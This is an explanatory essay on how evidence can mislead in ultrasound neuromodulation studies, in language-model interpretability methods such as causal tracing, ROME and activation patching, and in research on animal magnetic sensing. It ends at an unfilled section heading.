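The best human evidence for a local effect comes from *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain* (Kop, Mohammadjavadi et al., 2026), whose first two authors had led research on opposite sides of the dispute. The researchers stimulated the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, in 24 adults and compared the results with those of ultrasound aimed at a control site. Neither participants nor experimenters knew which condition was in use. Brain scans showed that stimulating the nucleus increased its response to images. The response also grew in the part of the visual cortex that receives input from the stimulated spot.

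A sound would be unlikely to affect only that patch of cortex. The team also used the scanner to measure how far the ultrasound displaced brain tissue, and found larger effects in people whose tissue moved more. Simulated intensity did not predict the response, so studies that rely on simulations may misjudge the dose.

Other human results are less settled. Fong, Kop and colleagues (2025), in *A double-blind replication attempt of offline 5Hz-rTUS-induced corticospinal excitability*, repeated a protocol that had reportedly made the motor cortex more excitable for up to 30 minutes afterwards. With 15 participants and a masking noise, they found no significant effect. But simulations showed that the ultrasound focus had missed the hand area in 67% of participants, so the result is weak evidence about what a well-aimed beam would do. Another group had aimed more precisely and found a lasting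 reduction in excitability.

As of late 2026, strong evidence shows that ultrasound can excite isolated neurons directly. There is also good evidence, though from fewer experiments, that ultrasound can affect living brains independently of hearing. This evidence does not validate earlier results that lacked auditory controls.

Recent human studies often combine several safeguards. *Rapid modulation of choice behavior by ultrasound* used both smooth pulses and a masking sound. The pulses repeated 500 times a second, which is within the range of hearing, so smoothing could soften the clicks but not remove the rhythm. *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* compared two targets with a sham in which a pad absorbed the ultrasound but let participants hear and feel the device.

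Cipriano and colleagues now expect experiments to include at least a sham that sounds like the real device and a control group that is deaf or hears a masking sound, and preferably to use smooth pulses. But in the animal experiments they reviewed, researchers applied controls for hearing less consistently than any other controls.

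## Activation patching and the search for where a model stores facts

In 2022 researchers used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to look for where a language model stores facts. They concluded that the MLPs in its middle layers store them. Within two years, other teams found that the method was a poor guide to which layers to edit, and that patching can change an answer through a pathway the model does not normally use, much as ultrasound can affect the brain through the ear.

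### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it works as follows:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" on entry, so the model usually loses the answer.
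3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted),

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the answer returns.

The team traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. The map had a second peak in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

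A clean activation in layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers added, so the peak alone does not show which layers retrieved the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored clean activations while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. This is good evidence that the MLPs in between do something essential.

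They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a subject and return stored facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt. To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output weights W of one MLP to

W + abᵀ,

where the vector b determines which inputs trigger the change and a determines what the MLP then adds. One edit might move the Space Needle to Paris. After such edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in nearly every test, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. Edits generalised best in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found its peak, and the team took this as confirmation that the facts were stored there.

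### Where edits work

That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made it fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They measured an edit's success by the rewrite score,

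(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is now the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as possible.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, tracing 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range researchers normally edited, but edits within that range still worked.

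These figures are less decisive than they look because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably came from that one layer, and tracing had little variation to predict at the others.

Hase and colleagues' other experiments largely answer this concern. They tried three more editing methods and four more tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. That left much of the variation unexplained, but adding tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to edit success in a task designed to resemble it, where the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points.

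Hase and colleagues themselves offer one reply, that locating a fact and editing it are different questions. Tracing tests which activations carry information about the fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change in the weights can alter the answer. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute.

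Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle-layer MLP could store any fact. If so, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the new fact, but it is weak evidence of where the model stored the old one. The tracing measurements therefore still stand after the negative result, but successful editing no longer independently confirms that tracing has found where a fact is stored.

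### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Researchers who patch a single direction within an activation often find that direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the direction whose patching best produces a desired change in the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

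Let s be the source activation, b the base activation that receives the patch, and v a direction of length one. Patching gives

b′ = b + (s·v − b·v)v.

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, x and y. The first tracks a concept, with a value of 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every normal input. The source is (1, 0), the base is (−1, 0), and the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. Then

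s·v − b·v = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2,

b′ = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The patch moves y from 0 to 1, which never happens in normal use, and the output changes. Patching x alone has no effect because the output does not depend on it. Patching y alone or replacing the whole activation also has no effect, because y is 0 in both runs. Patching along the diagonal direction changes the output only because it uses the difference in x to change y.

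Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. When a sentence about Mary and John going to a store stops at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but an earlier study had found that it contributes little to the task.

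This MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space cannot affect anything later. The team used DAS to find one direction in the hidden space and another in the residual stream just after the layer, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. The table shows how much each patch reduced the log-odds in favour of the correct name. A 100% reduction would mean that, on average, the model had no preference between the names.

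| What the team patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected, so the team removed the part of the patch that the three main heads reading the signal could not detect. The patch kept most of its effect. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, as one would expect if the patch had opened an unused pathway.

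The team got even stronger evidence from a null model, in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was larger than before. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP learned. A successful patch shows that a direction can control the output. To conclude that the model normally uses that direction, researchers must also assume that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to disclose this assumption in their papers.

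The same mechanism may explain why edits work in layers where tracing does not find the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that interventions along one direction could closely approximate ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Without the disconnected part of the direction, the interventions' rewrite scores fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a pathway through an MLP, whether or not that MLP stored the original fact.

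### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an interpretability illusion. Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that these patches reveal facts about a network's geometry. A representation spread over many neurons will usually have some part that later layers ignore, so in their view having such a part is no reason to reject the representation.

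Their main example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input t into the hidden activation (t, 0, t) and calculates the output as

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = t.

Both sides agree that the third coordinate carries the signal. But Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves 20% of the patch's effect. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the output is 5 with the full patch and 1.8 with the reduced patch.

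The 20% figure depends on how one scales the direction. The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is shorter than one, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again, so the genuine direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes after rescaling, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The test therefore does not distinguish the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that it is not a general definition of an illusion. It was more informative in GPT-2 small, where the MLP and the residual stream gave clearly different results.

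Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP patch had an effect worth explaining, since it changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often share a signal, so one of them may matter without changing the answer on its own. The model normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% cut in the log-odds would leave it at roughly 6 to 1, which is a substantial change but far from enough to reverse the answer.

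They also object to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction might do no more than produce one particular answer. This objection weakens the evidence from factual recall but not from the name task, where Makelov's team tested the directions on new sentences.

The two sides agree on most of the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar accuracies. In the example with two coordinates, they should agree on the result of every patch, because the dispute is about how to describe the activation. One can say that y is unused, or that the activation contains two features that push y in opposite directions:

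y = (x + y)/2 + (y − x)/2.

When x is 1 and y is 0, the features contribute +½ and −½ and cancel. The two descriptions are algebraically equivalent, so no intervention on this activation can distinguish them.

The two accounts would predict different results if the claim were that the model uses the direction on some ordinary text. Some inputs should then move y away from 0 without a patch, and holding y at 0 on those inputs should change the output. If the pathway is always dormant, holding y at 0 should never change the output. The predictions also differ if the claim is that the MLP learned the direction, since randomising the MLP's weights should then remove the effect. Randomising them in GPT-2 small did not remove it, which favours Makelov and colleagues on that narrower question.

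### Compensation and redundancy

Patching can make an unused pathway look important, and ablation can lead to the opposite error of overlooking an important component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model on factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance by how much its output directly raised the predicted answer's score, and separately by how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

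For most prompts and layers, the second number was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the answer's score, also lowered it less.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an attention layer adds 2 points to the score. When the layer is removed, a later attention layer adds 1 point more than usual and the MLPs subtract 0.5 less, so the score falls by only 0.5. Ablation would understate the layer's direct contribution by a factor of four. Researchers can measure that contribution by holding the later components at their normal values while they remove the layer. In the real model, ablation still lowered the score on average, so compensation was also incomplete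 there.

When components are redundant, several already do the same job, so none has to react when another is damaged. If heads A and B each supply enough information for the answer, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the answer. Causal tracing instead makes each head appear to account for the whole answer, because restoring either one in a corrupted run is enough to recover it.

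If the answer instead depends on both heads, removing either one destroys it and restoring either one alone does not recover it. Ablation therefore identifies components that are necessary for the answer, while restoration identifies components that are sufficient to recover it, and a component can easily be one without the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats compensation as a form of redundancy too. The direct remedy is to remove components in combination, but this soon requires a lot of computation. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and a backup may involve more than two.

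### Attention heads that failed a transfer test

In June 2026 Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* examined how much the usual evidence shows about an attention head's role. The study applied four tests:

| Test | Procedure | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the head's output to zero | The model's performance on these prompts depends on the head |
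| Decodability | Train a simple probe on the head's activations | The activations contain information about the task |
| Reversal | After ablation, restore the head's own activation from the same prompt | The head's contribution at those tokens can repair the damage |
| Transfer | Move the activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation | The activation carries the operation in a reusable form, provided that matched controls have less effect |

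Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and times, with factual questions as a control. For each model and task, the study selected the five attention heads whose removal harmed that task most relative to the other tasks. Probes on these heads' combined activations identified the task type with 76% to 93% accuracy. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and non-factual task.

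One of the most promising cases was a head in Qwen's first layer that helped add and subtract times. Removing it and four other heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring this head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, so it seemed a good candidate for carrying the requested operation.

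Quirke then moved its activation from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4. In a control, the source and target prompts asked for the same operation, and the rise was 1.338. The activation had carried something broader about the source prompt than the operation it asked for. Without the control, the result would have looked like a transfer of addition.

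The study reports eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests and contributed mainly while the model read the prompt. None passed the transfer test. In five cases the source answer's score fell or barely changed, and in the other three the effect was not specific to the operation. The eight failures are not independent, because two of the groups include heads that the study also tested separately, and all eight come from five combinations of model and task.

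In a further experiment that went beyond attention heads, Quirke found a direction in Qwen's residual stream that distinguished addition from subtraction in the brackets of sums such as (a + b) × c. Adding this direction to the activations never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 trials from addition to subtraction and 32 the other way. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 10.9% for each set of trials, although the intervention had very little effect in one of the sets.

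To check that such methods can detect a transferable state, Quirke added a known function vector to Qwen's prompts that left the task open. The success rate rose from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt asked for the opposite task, the same vector never changed the answer. Prompts in the main transfer test also state their task, so this control does not show that the main test could have detected a transferable state.

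A second control used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state that could override the prompt, and the intervention produced the other operation's answer 94% of the time, versus 33% for the best random control. But that state was in the residual stream, so the result does not show that the test can detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model.

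Redundancy could also explain the failures. When researchers move one head's activation into a subtraction prompt, the prompt still specifies subtraction, and other heads may still represent it. A head could represent the operation being transferred but be unable to override the others alone. The study shows that passing the first three tests does not guarantee transfer, but it does not show that these heads lack a reusable representation of the operation. Moving larger groups of heads together, along with the MLPs, would be a fairer test of whether the model has one.

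## Magnetic sensing in animals and engineered cells

Many animals can sense the Earth's magnetic field, but nobody yet knows how. Since 2003 researchers have attributed the ability to iron-rich nerve endings in pigeons' beaks, to magnetic cells in the noses of trout, and to a protein that works like a compass needle. Others have engineered proteins meant to let a magnet switch on nerve cells, and still others have reported a magnetic sense in fruit flies. Critics tested these claims by identifying the cells with independent methods, looking for contamination, calculating whether the effects were physically possible, and repeating experiments on a much larger scale. The results for trout and fruit flies are still disputed.

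### A sense without a known organ

During the migration season, a caged robin hops in the direction it would otherwise fly. In 1965 Wolfgang Wiltschko and Friedrich Merkel showed that changing the magnetic field around the bird changes this direction. *Myths in magnetosensation* (Nimpf and Keays, 2022) lists newts, turtles, lobsters and bats among the other animals with a magnetic sense.

The sensor is hard to find because magnetic fields pass freely through tissue, so it could be anywhere in the body. The field is also weak, from about 25 microtesla (µT) at the equator to 65 µT at the poles. Researchers have three main hypotheses:

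- **Magnetite.** Crystals of this magnetic iron oxide turn in the field and pull on ion channels. Some bacteria are known to steer with chains of such crystals.
- **Radical pairs.** The field changes the outcome of a light-driven reaction in the eye, probably in cryptochrome, a protein related to the body's daily clock.
- **Induction.** Moving the head through the field generates a small voltage in the fluid of the inner ear.

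### Iron-rich cells in the beak

In 2003 Gerta and Günther Fleissner and co-workers described iron-rich nerve endings at six places in the pigeon's upper beak. They used Prussian blue, a stain that marks iron. In *Avian Magnetoreception* (2010), Falkenberg, Fleissner and colleagues reported similar structures in garden warblers, European robins and chickens.

David Keays believed the claim when he set out to find the molecules involved. In a 2012 study led by Treiber, his group examined about 250,000 slices of beak from more than 200 pigeons. According to Science News' *Pigeon navigation finding called off-course*, one bird had 108,000 iron-containing cells, while another of the same age and sex had about 200. Such variation would be very strange in a sense organ. A third pigeon had tens of thousands of the cells at the site of a beak infection.

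This suggested that the cells were macrophages, immune cells that break down old red blood cells and store their iron. The group used antibodies to test whether the cells were neurons or macrophages. Nimpf and Keays report that fewer than 0.1% of more than 2,500 stained cells carried markers for neurons, while about 95% carried the immune markers MHC II and CD44. The second result matters more, because antibodies that worked badly could also explain the missing neuronal markers.

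The Fleissners replied that failing to find the nerve endings does not prove their absence, and that they had never claimed the beak's other cells lacked iron. A few nerve endings could go unnoticed among 100,000 macrophages. But the staining had been a large part of the evidence that the nerve endings existed, and it now had another explanation. Henrik Mouritsen, a co-author of the 2010 paper, told Science News that Keays's group was probably right.

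A later study of blackcaps, *Prussian blue technique is prone to yield false negative results*, traced the nerve that serves the beak and found no stained iron at its endings. The stain can miss iron, so the endings could still contain small magnetite crystals. Cutting this nerve impairs pigeons' ability to learn a magnetic task, which is separate evidence that the nerve matters for magnetic sensing. The nerve also serves the area around the eyes, so the sensor it connects to need not be in the beak.

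In interpretability, a feature's label is likewise a hypothesis about what the feature is, and it can be wrong, as the automated description of a feature for the word "Stark" was. Researchers need to test the label with evidence other than the examples it was based on.

### Cells that turn with a magnet

Prussian blue detects iron, but most iron in the body is not usefully magnetic. In *Magnetic characterization of isolated candidate vertebrate magnetoreceptor cells*, Eder, Cadiou and colleagues (2012) looked for magnetism directly. They separated cells from the lining of a trout's nose, rotated a magnetic field around them and picked out those that turned with it. They attributed the turning to crystals inside the cells, most likely magnetite.

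*Magnetic vector tomography reveals giant magnetofossils are optimised for magnetointensity reception* reports that these cells' magnetic energy in the Earth's field was 50 to 1,200 times the thermal energy, the typical energy of random molecular motion. A compass needle's magnetic energy has to exceed the thermal energy for the needle to hold its direction, so the cells were physically plausible sensors.

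A magnetic particle stuck to the outside of a cell would turn it just as well as magnetite inside. Edelman, Fritz and colleagues (2015), in *No evidence for intracellular magnetite in putative vertebrate magnetoreceptors*, applied the method to pigeons and found one magnetic cell in 476,000. The magnetic cells were about as magnetic as those from trout. The team then examined individual magnetic cells under an electron microscope and mapped their chemical elements. The particles producing the magnetism were outside the cells and contained iron, titanium and chromium. Dissection tools, blades and glassware can shed magnetic particles. The team also found nothing that looked like animal-made magnetite inside magnetic cells from trout.

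Other researchers have since challenged this correction. *Magnetic vector tomography* suggests that the contamination may have come from the reagents that Edelman and colleagues used to separate the trout cells, and adds that researchers working in a clean laboratory have found similar magnetic structures in salmon. *Conservation of magnetite biomineralization genes in all domains of life* describes clusters 200 to 300 nanometres across, each with about 100 to 200 particles. But the team extracted these clusters from digested tissue, so the images do not show which cells contained them.

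Contaminated reagents would weaken the case against magnetite in trout, but they would not restore the original evidence, because a cell turning in a magnetic field does not show whether the magnetic particle is inside it. Nimpf and Keays ask for repeated electron-microscope images, with chemical analysis, of magnetite inside identified sensory cells. Researchers now routinely check for foreign metals. *Multimodal imaging reveals no evidence for magnetite-based magnetoreceptors in the mole-rat eye* found little iron in the retina and cornea, and most of it occurred with titanium or chromium, so it was probably not biological.

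### Forty iron atoms against thermal motion

In late 2015 Siying Qin and co-workers in Beijing announced a "magnetic protein biocompass". They renamed an iron-binding protein MagR and reported that it forms a rod-shaped complex with cryptochrome. Each rod contains 40 iron atoms. On a microscope grid, about 45% of the rods lay roughly parallel to the Earth's field.

The biologist Markus Meister (2016), in *Physical limits to magnetogenetics*, calculated whether this was possible. A simple upper bound is enough to see the problem. An iron atom has at most five unpaired electrons, each with a magnetic moment (its strength as a magnet) of one Bohr magneton, or 9.27 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per tesla. If all 40 atoms pointed the same way in a field of 50 µT, their energy would be

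40 × 5 × (9.27 × 10⁻²⁴) × (5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 9 × 10⁻²⁶ J.

The thermal energy is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ J, some 40,000 times the rods' magnetic energy. Collisions with surrounding molecules would therefore turn the rods almost at random, with a bias towards the field of a few parts in 100,000. In a typical magnetic bacterium, the crystals' magnetic energy is about five times the thermal energy.

Even this bound is generous, because 40 scattered iron atoms should not align at all at room temperature. The smallest particles known to stay magnetised at that temperature are magnetite crystals with about a million closely packed iron atoms.

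Nimpf and Keays think contamination is the most likely reason that crystals of the protein seemed magnetic. They also question whether the complex exists in living animals. When their group used antibodies to pull cryptochrome 4 out of pigeon tissue, several proteins known to bind it came out too, but MagR never did.

Meister also examined two methods of magnetogenetics, which aims to make cells controllable by a magnet by giving them new genes. Both used ferritin, a hollow protein that stores up to a few thousand iron atoms. Wheeler and co-workers attached it to a channel thought to open under force, and called the result Magneto. Stanley and co-workers attached it to a channel that opens when heated. Ferritin has no lasting magnetisation at body temperature, but a field B gives it a magnetic moment ξB, where ξ measures how easily it magnetises. If the field changes with position x, the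 pull on one ferritin is

F = ξB × (dB/dx).

The table gives Meister's results in round numbers, together with the force, energy or warming that a channel would need.

| Proposed route | Calculated | Needed | Too small by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven field pulls on ferritin | 7 × 10⁻²³ N | 2 × 10⁻¹³ N | 3 billion |
| Neighbouring ferritins pull on each other | 3 × 10⁻²¹ N | 2 × 10⁻¹³ N | 70 million |
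| Field twists ferritin | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ J | 4 × 10⁻²¹ J | 13,000 |
| Ferritin heats its channel | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ K | 5 K | 30 billion |

The figure for the force needed to open a channel comes from channels in the ear, and a more sensitive channel might open with less. Greater sensitivity could hardly make up a factor of 3 billion, because random molecular motion would constantly open a channel that sensitive. The heating figure assumes ferritin filled with a cobalt-doped mineral, because researchers had measured no heating in ferritin with an ordinary iron-oxide core.

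These calculations rule out the proposed mechanisms, but the cells may still have responded for some other reason. Only repeating the experiments can test that. Nimpf and Keays cite two later studies, one of MagR in 2017 and one of Magneto in 2020, as well-controlled replication attempts that failed.

Some later proposals began with the physics. *The rotating magnetocaloric effect as a potential mechanism for natural magnetic senses* (2019) builds on work with synthetic magnetic sensors and proposes that magnetic nanoparticles in animals release heat as their orientation to the field changes. It calculates the conditions under which the heat could produce a biological signal and suggests experiments to distinguish this mechanism from others. For engineered cells, Meister suggests elongated ferritin in fields about 100 times stronger, or crystals like those of magnetic bacteria. A chemical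 mechanism could also avoid his limits, because a field can influence some reactions without overpowering thermal motion.

### Magnetic behaviour in fruit flies

Fruit flies seemed ideal for testing cryptochrome's role, because researchers can easily remove or replace the flies' genes. In 2008 Gegear, Reppert and co-workers let flies choose between two arms of a maze, one with a field of about 500 µT, ten times the Earth's. Untrained flies avoided the magnetic arm, while flies that had received sugar in such a field preferred it. Both responses required cryptochrome.

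In 2014 Fedele, Kyriacou and co-workers reported that a similar field made flies climb less under blue light but not under red. *Genetic analysis of cryptochrome in insect magnetosensitivity* notes that flies lacking cryptochrome did not climb even when there was no field, so testing them could not show whether the field's effect depends on the protein. Restoring the protein restored both the climbing and the magnetic effect, which is better evidence that the effect depends on it.

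In *No evidence for magnetic field effects on the behaviour of Drosophila*, Bassetto, Reichl and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments. They built an exact copy of the maze and ran equal currents through both arms so that both warmed equally, but arranged the currents to produce a field in one arm and cancel out in the other. The experimenters did not know which arm was magnetic. Over 48 months they tested 97,658 flies in 984 sets of about 100 and found no preference in trained or untrained flies.

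The team also tested 10,960 flies for climbing, 1,960 of them individually, and again found no magnetic effect. The tests could detect some differences in behaviour, since flies climbed faster under blue light than under red, and a mutant known to climb poorly also climbed poorly here.

Bassetto and colleagues argued that the original maze results were false positives. In the largest reported effect, 44.5% of untrained flies and 58.5% of trained ones chose the magnetic arm, based on 10 and 12 sets of flies. They calculated that an experiment of this size had only about a 10% chance of detecting such a difference. One gets nearly the same figure by counting each set as a single fly. The standard error of the difference is then

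√(0.445 × 0.555 / 10 + 0.585 × 0.415 / 12) ≈ 0.21,

which exceeds the difference itself, 0.14. But that is the right error only if all hundred flies in a set always go the same way. If they do not, the original experiment was more sensitive than Bassetto and colleagues allow.

Researchers from both original studies published critiques in 2024, and Bassetto, Reichl and colleagues answered them in *Bassetto et al. reply* (2024). In *Magnetic field effects on behaviour in Drosophila* (2024), Reppert generated 20 artificial datasets with the same averages as the original data. A method like the one he believes Bassetto's team used found a significant effect in 5 of them, while three other methods found one in all 20. He also rejects the charge that his team treated flies from the same set as independent, saying they compared averages for whole sets.

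Reppert seems right that the statistical criticism was too harsh, but the new null result does not depend on that criticism. He points out that the 2008 study used more than 39,500 flies, but it spread them over many conditions, with only 8 to 12 sets in each. The main maze tests in the new study had 50 sets per condition.

His other objection is stronger. To show that their flies could learn, Bassetto and colleagues trained them to associate odours with sugar, but they did this in Oxford and ran the magnetic tests in Oldenburg. If the chamber in Oldenburg was too dry or too cold for learning, the trained flies would have failed for that reason. This objection does not directly explain why untrained flies failed to avoid the field.

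*Magnetic field responses in Drosophila* (Kyriacou, 2024) challenges the climbing tests. In the 2014 study, 48% of flies reached the required height under blue light and 12% under red. In the first of the new experiments, only 26% of flies from the same strain reached it under blue light and 22% under red, so a magnetic effect would have been hard to detect. Kyriacou also reanalysed the new data and found that flies of another strain climbed higher in a zero field than in stronger ones.

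The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the criticism of the controls. Each field had its own control group with the coils' currents cancelled, and the zero-field flies barely differed from their controls in the group experiment. When the team tested flies individually, the effect of the field appeared to change with its strength (p = 0.017), but Kyriacou chose the strain and the comparisons after the data were public.

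Both critics cite *Positive geotactic behaviors induced by geomagnetic field in Drosophila* as an independent replication. It found that flies from five strains positioned themselves higher when the team cancelled the Earth's field. This result supports a magnetic sense in flies, but the study is not a close replication, because it removed a field of 45 µT instead of adding one of 500 µT.

The new study is strong evidence against a large, easily repeated effect in the maze, and weaker evidence about climbing. Bassetto and colleagues go further and doubt that flies can sense such weak fields at all, but they did not test most of the other reported effects.

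### Radical pairs after the fly dispute

The radical-pair hypothesis has lost some of its most convenient evidence, which came from flies, but it does not depend on that evidence. When light strikes cryptochrome, an electron moves from one part of the protein to another, leaving two unpaired electrons. Their spins, which make each electron a tiny magnet, can be in a singlet or a triplet arrangement. A magnetic field alters how the pair switches between the two. If the two arrangements lead to different chemical products, the field changes how much of each product forms.

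Nimpf and Keays object that the field's effect on the spins is more than a million times weaker than the thermal energy. This sounds like the argument that ruled out MagR, but it is less damaging here. A compass needle has to resist random collisions, whereas the light-driven reaction creates the two spins in a definite arrangement, and collisions disturb spins only weakly. What matters is whether the arrangement lasts long enough for the field to change it. An electron spin turns about 28 billion times a second per tesla, so in a field of 50 µT one turn takes

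1 / (28 × 10⁹ × 5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.7 microseconds.

The pair therefore has to survive and keep its spins coherent for roughly a microsecond, which is demanding but not impossible.

The best evidence comes from birds. Migratory birds orient under blue and green light but not under red. Weak radio-frequency fields disrupt their orientation, and such fields can affect electron spins but should not move a magnetite crystal. Purified cryptochrome 4 forms long-lived radical pairs that respond to magnetic fields, but those experiments used a field of 30 millitesla, about 600 times the Earth's. Monarch butterflies, which also migrate, need a form of cryptochrome for magnetic orientation.

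Important parts of the explanation are still missing. The light-absorbing molecule in cryptochrome absorbs at 320 to 500 nm when it is ready to form the radical pair, but birds also orient in green light at 565 nm. Cryptochrome 4 occurs in every type of retinal cell, so it is unclear how a bird would tell a magnetic signal from a visual one. Gassab and colleagues call radical-pair chemistry a "viable framework" for magnetic sensing and rank it among the most mature cases in quantum biology, but they consider it uncertain which radicals act in living animals and how they produce a nerve signal. As of late 2026, the radical-pair mechanism is the best-supported explanation for birds' light-dependent compass, but it is not established.

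### New candidates in pigeons

Pigeons may also have a compass that works in the dark. *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain* (2026) found that magnetic fields activate a brain region that processes balance, even without light. In a statement from LMU Munich, Keays, who co-led the work, attributes this to the inner ear, but brain activity alone does not identify the sensor. Induction in the inner ear is at least physically possible. Nimpf and Keays report that head movements could produce 7.9 to 9.6 nanovolts per centimetre in a pigeon's ear canals, and that known electric senses can detect 5.

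More recently, macrophages have themselves been proposed as the magnetic sensor. In May 2026, Clivia Lisowski and co-workers reported that pigeon livers contain many iron-rich macrophages close to nerve fibres. *An iron compass in the liver* (Liu, Fang and Sankowski, 2026) describes how the team gave trained pigeons a drug that kills macrophages and released them 19 km from home. Under cloud, the treated birds scattered and did not return that day, while untreated birds got home in about 70 minutes. In sunshine, the treated birds found their way home.

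The sunny flights are a useful control, because a drug that made the birds ill should have affected them in any weather. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, the neuroscientist Pascal Malkemper suggests that the drug may still have agitated the birds. Nervous birds might cope worse without the sun. The drug also kills macrophages throughout the body, so the flights do not show that the liver's macrophages matter.

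The physics is also difficult, because these macrophages store their iron in ferritin. Using Meister's value of 2.4 × 10⁻²² J/T² for ξ, the energy that the Earth's field gives one ferritin is at most

½ξB² = ½ × (2.4 × 10⁻²²) × (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻³¹ J.

About 13 billion ferritins would have to act together to match the thermal energy. At 12 nm each, they would fill about 23,000 cubic micrometres, while a cell 20 micrometres across holds only about 4,200. Even a macrophage packed solid with ordinary ferritin would therefore align poorly with the Earth's magnetic field.

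Lisowski's team proposes that many aligned cells reinforce one another, and its measurements suggest that the iron in the liver is more strongly magnetic than isolated iron atoms would be. Researchers would need a detailed calculation to determine whether that is enough. They would also need to remove macrophages only from the liver, and another group would need to repeat the flights.

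## Language models that report injected concepts

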